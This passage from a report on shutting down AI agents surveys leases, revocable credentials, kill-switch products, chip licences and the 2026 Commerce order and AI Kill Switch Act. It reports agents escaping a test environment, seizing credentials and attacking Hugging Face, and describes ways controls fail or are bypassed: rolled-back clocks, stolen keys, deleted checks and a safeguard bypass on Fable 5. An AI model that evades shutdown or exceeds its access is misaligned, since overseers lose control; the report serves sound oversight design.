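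Gray and Cheriton assumed that clocks work properly. A computer with a slow clock may keep using a lease that the server considers expired. In their setting this was a rare fault, but someone who controls an agent's machine could set its clock back deliberately. It is safer for an outside service to check the expiry time against its own clock.

### Renewal without anyone watching

Programs usually renew their leases automatically. Gray and Cheriton point out that a computer that renews its leases in advance will keep doing so even when it is idle. An automatic renewal therefore shows only that the program is running and nobody has revoked its permission. If OpenAI's agents had run on the same lease terms as the invoice agent in 2026, the server would have renewed their lease about 6,000 times between the alert on June 27 and the shutdown on July 19.

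A person could approve some of the renewals instead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes expiring chip licences as a "pause button" for AI development, allows for renewal either digitally or through a process that involves people. If a person has to approve the renewal, the lease expires when nobody is paying attention. But people who have to approve hundreds of renewals a day will probably stop reading the requests, and a lease that needs only one approval a day lets an agent keep running for up to 24 hours after it is revoked.

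A lease also has to control something the agent needs. If the agent's own program checks the expiry date, anyone who can edit the program can delete the check, as someone did with WannaCry's kill-switch check. The designs below put the check outside the agent's program.

### Access only to a hosted model

The most widely used design is to offer a model only as a hosted service. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

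Shevlane describes two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what purpose. Controls on modification and reproduction prevent customers from altering the model or making their own version. The use controls depend on the second set, because a customer with a copy can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

A developer who publishes a model cannot take it back, and the people who download it can pass it on. Publishing only part of it does not solve the problem. Microsoft researchers released their chatbot DialoGPT without the code that generates its replies because they worried it might produce offensive text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had a fully working chatbot.

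A hosted model works like a lease of zero length, since the agent needs the provider's permission at every step. Zero-length leases put a heavy load on the file servers that Gray and Cheriton studied, because every read required a check. The agent already has to contact the provider to use the model, so the check adds very little load.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives structured access its highest rating for technological readiness, meaning that no technical hurdles remain. It rates the security of model weights one level lower because that still needs significant effort. Theft of the weights would defeat the design, as would a switch to another provider or to an open-weight model that does the job well enough.

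Critics object that structured access concentrates power in AI companies. Shevlane replies that developers could let other organisations decide on access, or governments could regulate the developers. Either would change who can stop an agent, but the agent would still depend on the hosted model.

### Credentials that expire

Short-lived credentials apply the idea of a lease to the services an agent uses. The invoice agent might receive a token that gives it access to the accounting system for an hour, after which it must request another. The firm can end the agent's access by refusing that request.

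Okta, which sells identity software, offers what it calls a kill switch for AI agents. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorises it. After that, the agent cannot get new tokens, but its existing ones keep working until they expire or the administrator revokes them separately. These steps are manual, though Okta plans to add automatic triggers.

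A revoked token keeps working until a service checks it. The software company Elastic says in *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* that revoked tokens in its product for building agents stop working "at the next validation". A service that checks a token only at the start of a long session could therefore keep serving an agent after someone has revoked its access.

Emergency revocation has also become more precise. On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, it used to remove all of a user's credentials at once. Administrators can now revoke a single type, according to GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026). This does less damage to legitimate work, which should make administrators less reluctant to act. But the agent may hold a credential of another type that nobody thought to revoke.

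Many companies already use short-lived credentials, which work well when the owner knows which ones an agent has. They don't stop an agent from finding someone else's credentials, as OpenAI's agents did. An agent with its own copy of a model can also keep planning after its last token expires, and can still use anything that doesn't require a token.

### Products sold as kill switches

MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch routes an agent's requests to its model through a gateway called a model proxy. When an operator quarantines the agent, the gateway blocks requests that carry the agent's identity. MuleSoft says this avoids having to shut down the whole system the agent runs on, along with every healthy agent there.

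An operator can reverse a quarantine with one command. MuleSoft argues that this makes people more willing to act on a suspicion, because a mistake causes a few seconds of downtime instead of a weekend of repairs. That is plausible, given how long OpenAI's staff let their tests run, but MuleSoft has not published evidence that customers act sooner.

The product's instructions, MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, say that a quarantine covers only the model proxies where the customer has applied the kill-switch policy, which the customer has to do one proxy at a time. The announcement says that a quarantine blocks traffic across every model proxy at once. An agent that reached a model by another route, for example with a stolen key, would bypass the gateway.

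A companion policy detects suspicious behaviour only if the customer adds rules. By default, it waits an hour before repeating the same alert about the same agent. A person must review the case before anything is quarantined, so the product depends on someone noticing the alert and being willing to act on it.

A firm can set up this kind of control for all the agents it runs. Reid and colleagues point out that when organisations share an environment, none of them can control every agent in it. The wholesale firm can quarantine its own invoice agent, but if a supplier's agent floods it with false invoices, the firm can only block that agent's messages and ask the supplier to stop the agent.

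### Weights that need a key from outside

An owner who wants to run a model on rented or distant computers can encrypt its weights and keep the key somewhere else. The computer then has to prove that it is running approved software before it receives the key:

1. The owner stores the encrypted weights on the computer. Without the key, they are useless.
2. The computer starts a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's operator should not be able to read.
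3. The processor signs a report on the software running there, using a secret that its manufacturer built into the chip.
4. A key server elsewhere checks the report and sends the key to the protected area.
5. The protected area decrypts the weights and runs the model.

The owner can refuse the key the next time the computer requests it. But a model that is already running has been decrypted, so it will continue until it restarts or its software discards the key. To get the effect of a ten-minute lease, the approved software would have to stop the model and delete the decrypted weights whenever a renewal failed.

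Cloud companies already sell the main components. Microsoft's Azure, for example, can release keys in this way to protect customers' confidential data. The method is harder to apply to large AI models, the largest of which need many processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the protected environments on AI processors did not yet support work spread across several processors.

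Researchers have also repeatedly broken into protected environments. Ansari lists several attacks on Intel's version, some of which extract secrets from side effects such as the computation's timing or power use. An attacker who extracted the decrypted weights would no longer need the key server. The key server itself must also be out of the agent's reach, since OpenAI's agents obtained a key that let them issue their own administrator credentials.

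### Chips that need a renewable licence

A more ambitious proposal puts the check in the processor. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests adding a security module to every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would stop the chip from running unless it had approved software and, where required, a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. The licence could be a temporary password for a set amount of computation, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes.

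Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives one of the most detailed designs. It spreads thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each controlling a simple but essential part of its work:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero and does not let its part of the chip work.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licensing authority.
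3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip again.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The chip stops by default because, as Petrie explains, nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

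Using thousands of blocks makes tampering much harder. An attacker normally needs to find only one weakness, but here would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100.

This kind of licence measures computation, whereas the invoice agent's lease measures time. A chip working at half speed would take twice as long to use up its allowance, so the authority could not predict exactly when the chip would stop. In a scheme that Ansari describes, a chip with an expired licence would slow to 1 per cent of its normal performance instead of stopping. An agent's ten-second planning step would then take almost 17 minutes.

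An earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), proposes adding licences through an update to firmware, the basic software built into a device. This design could arrive sooner, within a year on existing chips that have certain common security features. It would be easier to defeat with physical access to the chip, though the attack might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

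Ansari assessed 20 hardware-related controls and judged that built-in off-switches still need research and development, while cloud companies were already using their power to suspend customers. He cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chip companies had started in April 2026, when he wrote, the controls would become widespread sometime between late 2031 and 2034.

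A chip licence is also the wrong control for many purposes, because it applies to the processor regardless of what software is running. An agent that rented a licensed chip with a stolen account would have a valid licence. To stop that agent, the authority would need to know which chips it was using, and refusing their licences would also halt everyone else's work on them. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) makes a similar objection to switching off whole chips and proposes slowing AI work when necessary. It adds that most earlier designs guard against people who should not have the chip rather than against the AI model running on it.

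### Who would hold the licensing key

Whoever holds the signing key decides which chips can run. *Resourced Authority* (2026) models agents that run on signed, expiring licences and treats custody of this key as a basic assumption of the system. A regulator might hold the key, or several representatives might have to sign together.

Requiring several signatures prevents a thief with one key from issuing licences. If every participating government must approve each renewal, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing, but if all must agree to disable a chip, any one can keep it running. Ansari found both arrangements in the proposals, and considers the political objection to remote disabling stronger than the technical one because many countries would not accept a switch that a rival could use against them.

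Losing the key would be as serious as theft. Petrie notes that if an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would be permanently disabled. He suggests keeping encrypted backups in different places, although each one is another copy someone could try to steal.

Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, opposes building kill switches or backdoors into them. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspected tracking features, it called such controls "a gift to hackers", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia points out that its processors also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems.

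This argument is strong against putting a switch in every processor but weaker against CNAS's proposal, which is mainly for specialised data-centre chips. Nvidia's objection also concerns switches that work without the user's knowledge and consent. Its own Sentry design leaves the power to quarantine agents with the operator.

Nvidia has accepted a milder control and will require some cloud providers outside the United States to verify where their chips are with its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). A bill before the US Congress would also require location checks. The semiconductor industry's association has called them "potentially infeasible", but one of the bill's cosponsors says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could be done (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,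 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Location checks would become a shutdown point only if chips were built to stop working when nobody could verify where they were.

### When the permission server fails

An outage in Amazon's cloud shows what happens when a large system loses its leases. Late on October 19, 2025, Pacific time, a software fault removed the internet address of an important database, and many popular apps and websites stopped working. According to Amazon, the fault also affected the system that manages its physical servers. That system held a lease on each server and needed the database to renew it.

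The leases gradually expired while the database was unavailable for a little over two and a half hours. When it came back, so many servers needed new leases at once that the attempts timed out before they could finish and went back into the queue. Engineers had to limit the incoming work and restart parts of the system, and they needed about three more hours to restore all the leases. The lease problem therefore lasted more than twice as long as the database outage.

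Losing a lease prevented Amazon from starting new customer programs on those servers but did not affect programs already running there. That is sensible for a cloud company, but a permission requirement that worked the same way would not stop a rogue agent that was already running.

An outage of that length would have stopped every agent with a ten-minute or one-hour lease, but not an agent with a three-day lease. For this reason, Petrie recommends chip licences that last for days, with satellite links or even hand-carried storage devices as a backup. However, a chip could then also keep running for days after the authority wanted to end its licence.

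Companies that suffer an outage have a reason to weaken the check that caused it. In June 2025, the part of Google's cloud that checks whether requests are authorised crashed around the world, disrupting many other companies' services for hours. Google promised to redesign it to fail open, which means letting requests through when the check isn't working. This makes the service more reliable, but if an agent needed the same check's permission to run, an attacker could keep the agent running without permission by crashing the check.

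### A safe way to stop

Drone makers have had to decide in advance what a drone should do when it loses contact, because switching off the motors would make it fall. Many consumer drones can hover, land or fly back to where they took off. None of these is always safe, since a hovering drone eventually runs out of battery, landing is dangerous over water, and a drone flying home may hit something on the way.

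The fallback for a lost connection can also fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from returning to base as it should have. It flew 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control.

When its lease expires, an agent that handles invoices can finish or cancel the payment in progress, record where it stopped, and start nothing new. An agent that controls a chemical plant may need much longer and may have to hand over to a simpler control system. MuleSoft advises customers to decide beforehand what a gradual stop and an immediate stop would mean for each critical agent, and to practise stopping and restoring an agent that is not doing real work.

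Giving a revoked agent time to finish safely means it can run for longer. If the invoice agent had two minutes to close its current payment, the limit would rise from ten minutes to twelve. Something the agent does not control has to enforce that limit, or the agent could keep going by never declaring itself finished. When a chip runs out of allowance, the agent has no time to finish unless the owner has planned for it. If the chip slows to 1 per cent of its normal speed, it might have enough computing power left for a simple shutdown routine, but not for much else.

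### What a copied model leaves behind

A tether may control the model itself or only one installation of it. The difference matters a great deal if the agent, or a thief, can take the weights somewhere else, but not much if the agent has malfunctioned and has no other copy to run.

| Design | Status | What happens to a copy of the weights elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | In wide use | It runs without the provider |
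| Short-lived credentials | In wide use | It runs, but needs other credentials to use protected services |
| Kill-switch product | On sale | It runs if it does not go through the gateway |
| Encrypted weights | Components on sale; harder for the largest models | An encrypted copy is useless without the key; a decrypted copy runs freely |
| Chip licence | Proposed | It runs on any licensed chip and on older chips that need no licence |
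| Chip licence tied to particular weights | Suggested for future work | It runs only on chips that do not enforce the licence, unless someone licenses it |

The last design comes closest to controlling the model itself. Petrie suggests a future licence could permit computation only for specific weights or approved tasks. Even a slightly altered copy would then need a new licence, but so would any model that a legitimate customer adapted. Barnett and colleagues list a related idea, models that can run only on particular hardware, and give it their lowest readiness rating, meaning it has no working prototype.

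Open-weight models that people have already downloaded can't be made to require outside permission. Only controls on the chips could still stop those copies, and chips sold before such controls existed would keep running them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes this as a real but not fatal limitation, because new chips would gradually replace the old. That replacement would do more to restrict the largest models, which need many of the latest chips, than small ones, which an old chip can run for as long as it lasts.

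## Who may shut an AI system down: laws and a 2026 order

Every design in the previous section needs someone with the authority to refuse permission. In June 2026, the US government claimed that authority over two hosted models under an export control law.

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday, June 9. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. At 5:21 pm that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties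 and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Without touching a computer, the government had stopped a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an agent that could switch to one of them could keep working.

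### Whether using a model counts as an export

The letter cited two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce can do this through an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

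That breadth is one legal weakness, because the rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries and the order covered foreign nationals from every country. It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, since a person who sends a prompt and reads the reply never receives the weights or the code. The Commerce Department said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have had that power.

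Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defence of the order, which is that access to a model could give away much of what its weights contain. Someone could do this through distillation, by sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay doubts this argument because the export rules do not count giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

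Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He suggested that a model's answer could be controlled technology if someone needed it to develop a controlled item, but the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention specific answers. His larger complaint, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises it, is that the government has enormous power over advanced AI and no coherent legal standard for when to use it.

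On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Commerce whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the law on emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review. He said letters of this kind did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

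An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never decide whether access is an export.

### How the order ended

According to Anthropic, the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

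Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor. Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but the letter did not include that evaluation, so outsiders had little to compare with the company's account.

Commerce lifted the order in two steps. On June 26 it allowed approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it withdrew the remaining controls, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also flagged harmless programming requests more often.

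According to DW, the company had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Commerce kept the option to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

The withdrawal hurt some of the people using the models for defence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that it weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

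### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was one of the four members who questioned the order. On July 23 he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to give the government an explicit shutdown power. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier, but the incident probably did not shape the bill's terms. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated July 13, before the break-in became public.

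The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that meets all of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

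The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to few companies. A lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* expects the revenue threshold to exempt businesses that only use AI. The wholesale firm with the invoice agent would be exempt, but its model provider might be covered.

The revenue condition could also leave out the newest models. A model released in June earned nothing the year before, so if regulators counted each model's revenue separately, the law would not cover it until at least the following January. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would update the definitions every year, which might let it close this gap.

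### What a company would have to be able to do

The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says that developers of AI systems would need the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". Under the text of the bill, a company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access to it, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

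Throttling, or slowing a system, is not on that list but is one of the graduated measures that the government must consider when it writes the detailed rules. Others include disabling a single capability and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The government must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that no current law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models (*AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). Companies can usually shut down a model they host, as Anthropic showed in June. It is harder to shut down every running version quickly. OpenAI took ten days to find all the running versions of its research model in July 2026. The bill neither defines "shut down" nor sets a time limit for it,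 so its effect on a case like OpenAI's would depend on the rules that CISA wrote.

### When Homeland Security could act

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A credible risk of an incident would not be enough. The bill recognises four kinds:

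- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

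Only the second kind requires a minimum level of harm. Read literally, "loss of control" could include a customer-service agent offering unapproved discounts. The main safeguard is that the Secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes lawmakers who want kill switches for leaving unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

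The definition may also be too narrow, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Under the bill, red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, and the agents had escaped from theirs, so the government could argue that the exclusion no longer applied. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the exclusion still applied.

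A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face could begin and end before the government heard about it. The report could still help officials stop a system that was continuing to cause harm.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Defying an order could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would then have five days to answer. If the Secretary did not answer, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review it.

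The bill apparently would not have authorised the June order, because tricking a model into finding software flaws is not one of the four kinds of incident unless serious harm follows. But the bill would leave Commerce's export powers in place, so the government could still try to use them in the same way.

In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, a member will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will have the majority and Lieu will hold the fourth-ranking post in their House leadership.

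### The stop button in Europe and the shutdown duty in California

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the people who use a high-risk AI system the power to stop it. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or control parts of critical infrastructure. Article 14, which does not yet apply, requires providers to design these systems so that a person can oversee them and, where appropriate, interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that "allows the system to come to ...".

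The reference to a safe state matters for equipment that is dangerous to stop abruptly, such as the chemical plant in the first section. The Kill Switch Act requires regulators to consider disruption to infrastructure but does not require a safe stop.

Under Article 14, each installed copy of a high-risk system should come with its own stop button. A hospital could halt its copy even if the developer had gone bankrupt, but the developer would gain no power over that copy. A thief who stole the software could remove the button. The duty also depends on what a system is for, so an agent that matches invoices would probably not count as high-risk, however capable its model was.

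Article 93 of the law is closer to the American shutdown power. It lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. A recall would not reach weights that other people have already downloaded.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that included a shutdown requirement, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The requirement would have applied mainly to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training, the finished model and any modified versions, but only those under the developer's control. Lawmakers clarified this limit after open-source developers objected that nobody could promise to shut down model weights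 on other people's computers.

SB 1047 would have covered some of those other computers through the companies that rent them out. If a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the cloud company would have had to be able to shut down whatever the customer was using to train or run models. This could have stopped a stolen copy on a very large cluster, but it would have missed most agents, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

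Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost and could miss smaller ones used in dangerous settings. SB 53, the law on advanced AI that he signed in 2025, requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require a shutdown capability.

| Measure | Who would stop the system | Copies outside the developer's control |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Anthropic, on the orders of Commerce | Unaffected |
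| AI Kill Switch Act | The company, on the orders of Homeland Security | Covered only if another company that meets the conditions runs them |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system where it is used | Each high-risk system should have its own stop, which someone could remove |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer, or a cloud company for some large customers | Outside the developer's duty; some copies on large rented clusters covered |

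The Kill Switch Act would require CISA to consider how developers make their weights available when it updates the definitions, which leaves some room to extend the bill's coverage. As written, the bill could cover a large cloud company that offers someone else's open-weight model as a hosted service, if the company earns enough from it.

### A tool for political pressure

The June order shows how a shutdown power can give officials leverage over a company. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system in which developers could show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. The possibility of an order like the one Anthropic received makes that system less voluntary. When a congressman asked in July how the government could compel the next company to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at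 our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch over American AI companies whenever somebody reports a vulnerability. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order, but would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

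These suspicions are hard to test because the government acted through a private letter and gave no reasons. The Kill Switch Act would make similar abuse harder because it defines the incidents that justify an order, requires a report to Congress, and lets a court review the decision. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law.

The safeguards would work slowly, however. The Secretary who issued the order would also decide the first appeal, which could take a week from the date of the order. A court might take longer, and a company could lose many customers before it won. A government that wanted to punish a company might instead use the export powers, which the bill leaves in place.

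### Countries that depend on a foreign model

The order caused particular alarm abroad. In India, Kohli (2026) wrote in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that a model businesses had built their work on had disappeared overnight. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that the order also angered Europeans and that Chinese competitors were gaining ground.

Christakis (2026) replies in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate switch against Europe, since it may have reflected a real security concern, even if the response was mistaken. The details partly support him, because the restriction applied to foreigners from every country, and in practice Americans lost access too.

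But a country can be vulnerable to a shutdown that was not aimed at it. Any hospital or bank that relied on Fable 5 lost access to it, whatever the US government intended. Governments and companies that fear a repeat have a reason to develop their own models or run open-weight ones, which an order to an American provider would not affect. A government that uses a shutdown point too freely may therefore lose it. It is too early to tell whether the June order will have that effect on a large scale.

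Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States cannot stop the spread of advanced AI through export controls, but could regulate it better at home. Their argument would fit the Kill Switch Act's approach more closely than the June order's. A domestic shutdown law would still affect foreign customers whenever the government used it against a model they relied on.

### Attackers and dependent services

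An attacker who gained control of a company's shutdown system could disable a service for all its customers. Under the bill, Homeland Security would send a shutdown order to the company, whose staff could check that it was genuine before carrying it out. The government would not have a switch of its own. A provider of a hosted model also needs a way to turn it off regardless of the bill, so the added risk may be modest.

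The bill does not specify how companies should protect the mechanism. In the Hugging Face incident, agents obtained administrator rights on one of OpenAI's own servers, so they might have been able to reach a shutdown system on the same network. An agent that gained control of such a system could disable it or use it against the company's other services. The details that companies gave the government would also be useful to an attacker. The bill exempts them from public-records laws, but the exemption would not prevent a break-in at the agency holding them.

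A legitimate order could harm customers as much as an attack. According to TechTarget, some companies are adding terms similar to a kill switch to their contracts with AI suppliers. Customers can prepare by arranging a second model, and the bill's graduated measures include moving services to a backup. In June, customers who lost Fable 5 could still use Anthropic's older models.

But a backup also lets a misbehaving agent keep running after an order aimed at one model. A sensible arrangement would move a hospital's records system to the backup but would not move the suspect agent. The power to suspend individual accounts could help if the company knew which accounts the agent was using.

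### Weights that are already public

None of these laws could recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. The Kill Switch Act would not cover someone who runs such a model at home. The chip licences described in the previous section might eventually stop some copies from running, but no law discussed here requires such licences.

Lieu answers that the immediate danger comes from closed-weight models, whose weights companies do not release. In August he said Congress needed to act that year because advanced models of this kind were already breaking into other companies, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). That accurately describes the Hugging Face incident. A law that applies only to hosted models would still cover many of the most capable systems before anyone could release or steal their weights.

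It would do less about abilities that weaker models share. When Anthropic checked the flaws in Amazon's report, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the other models that found them and reproduced the demonstration. It remained available throughout the eighteen days of the June order.

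## Assessments of stopping an agent that already supplies itself

Most of the laws in the previous section work through a company that runs the model. A self-sufficient agent would not depend on such a company, but the suppliers of its processors, electricity, money and network connection could still refuse to serve it.

Nobody has publicly reported an agent that already supplies itself, so the assessments below are expert judgements rather than test results. The closest real experience comes from botnet takedowns, but botnets do not look for new suppliers by themselves.

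### Finding the machines

Before people can cut off a machine, they have to know that the agent is running on it. In an appendix on emergency shutdown, Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing an agent through its IP address. In their optimistic case, the agent has spread to only a few data centres, which investigators can easily find. In the pessimistic case, many copies run on personal computers or a botnet, and tracking them down could be "effectively impossible".

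Investigators would also need to work out who was behind the agent. *Infinite Potential*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played senior officials advising the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who was responsible emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. A government just accused of launching the attack is unlikely to help shut down servers on its territory. The exercise tested how people would make decisions, not whether a shutdown would work.

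### Refusing it computers and money

Barnett and colleagues propose strong identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work sites to make it harder for an agent to get computers, money or human help. Large cloud companies now mainly check that a new customer can pay, though they may also ask a business for its registration details or tax number. Some smaller companies rent out powerful processors with almost no checks.

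A stricter check could require a real person to prove their identity before renting such processors. This would inconvenience honest customers, exclude some who lack the right documents, and give cloud companies more personal data to protect. An agent could still take over an existing account or pay someone to open one, and it would need only one careless supplier. The case for checks is strongest for large rentals, because few customers need hundreds of processors and a company can review each of them closely.

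Payment firms could serve only registered agents, or require registration for payments above a certain amount. The amount would be hard to set. At the rents that Air and colleagues estimate for smaller models, an agent could keep one copy running for $24 to $48 a day. A threshold low enough to catch those payments would also catch many ordinary purchases by legitimate agents. Some cryptocurrency services would ignore the rule, but the large exchanges are more likely to comply, and they are the most useful to an agent with a lot of money to convert.

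Once investigators have linked the agent to a particular account or machine, they can cut it off in several ways, which differ mainly in how many other people they affect.

| Measure | Who else it could harm | How the agent might continue |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a cloud account | The account's real owner, if the agent stole it | Use another account or company |
| Freeze a payment account | Its real owner and anyone waiting to be paid | Use computers it has already paid for, or other funds |
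| Slow down a group of processors | Other customers who share them | Work more slowly |
| Cut the power to a data centre | All its customers, perhaps including hospitals and banks | Run copies elsewhere |
| Block its traffic | Everyone who shares the blocked addresses | Use other routes, or work offline |

Cutting the power by hand has one advantage over a software command: an agent skilled at hacking cannot intercept it. This could matter if a cloud company lets AI agents manage its computers. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) warns that the systems meant to stop AI programs could fail when needed if agents' combined permissions let them decide which programs run.

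The paper uses a formal model to check whether a program can start again after someone stops it. If a fix leaves agents able to restart the program, it is guaranteed to work only in the situations its designers considered. Restricting the restart action works in every situation the model covers. The agents in the model follow fixed rules, so the result shows what a set of permissions would allow but doesn't predict what real agents would do.

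### Blocking it on the network

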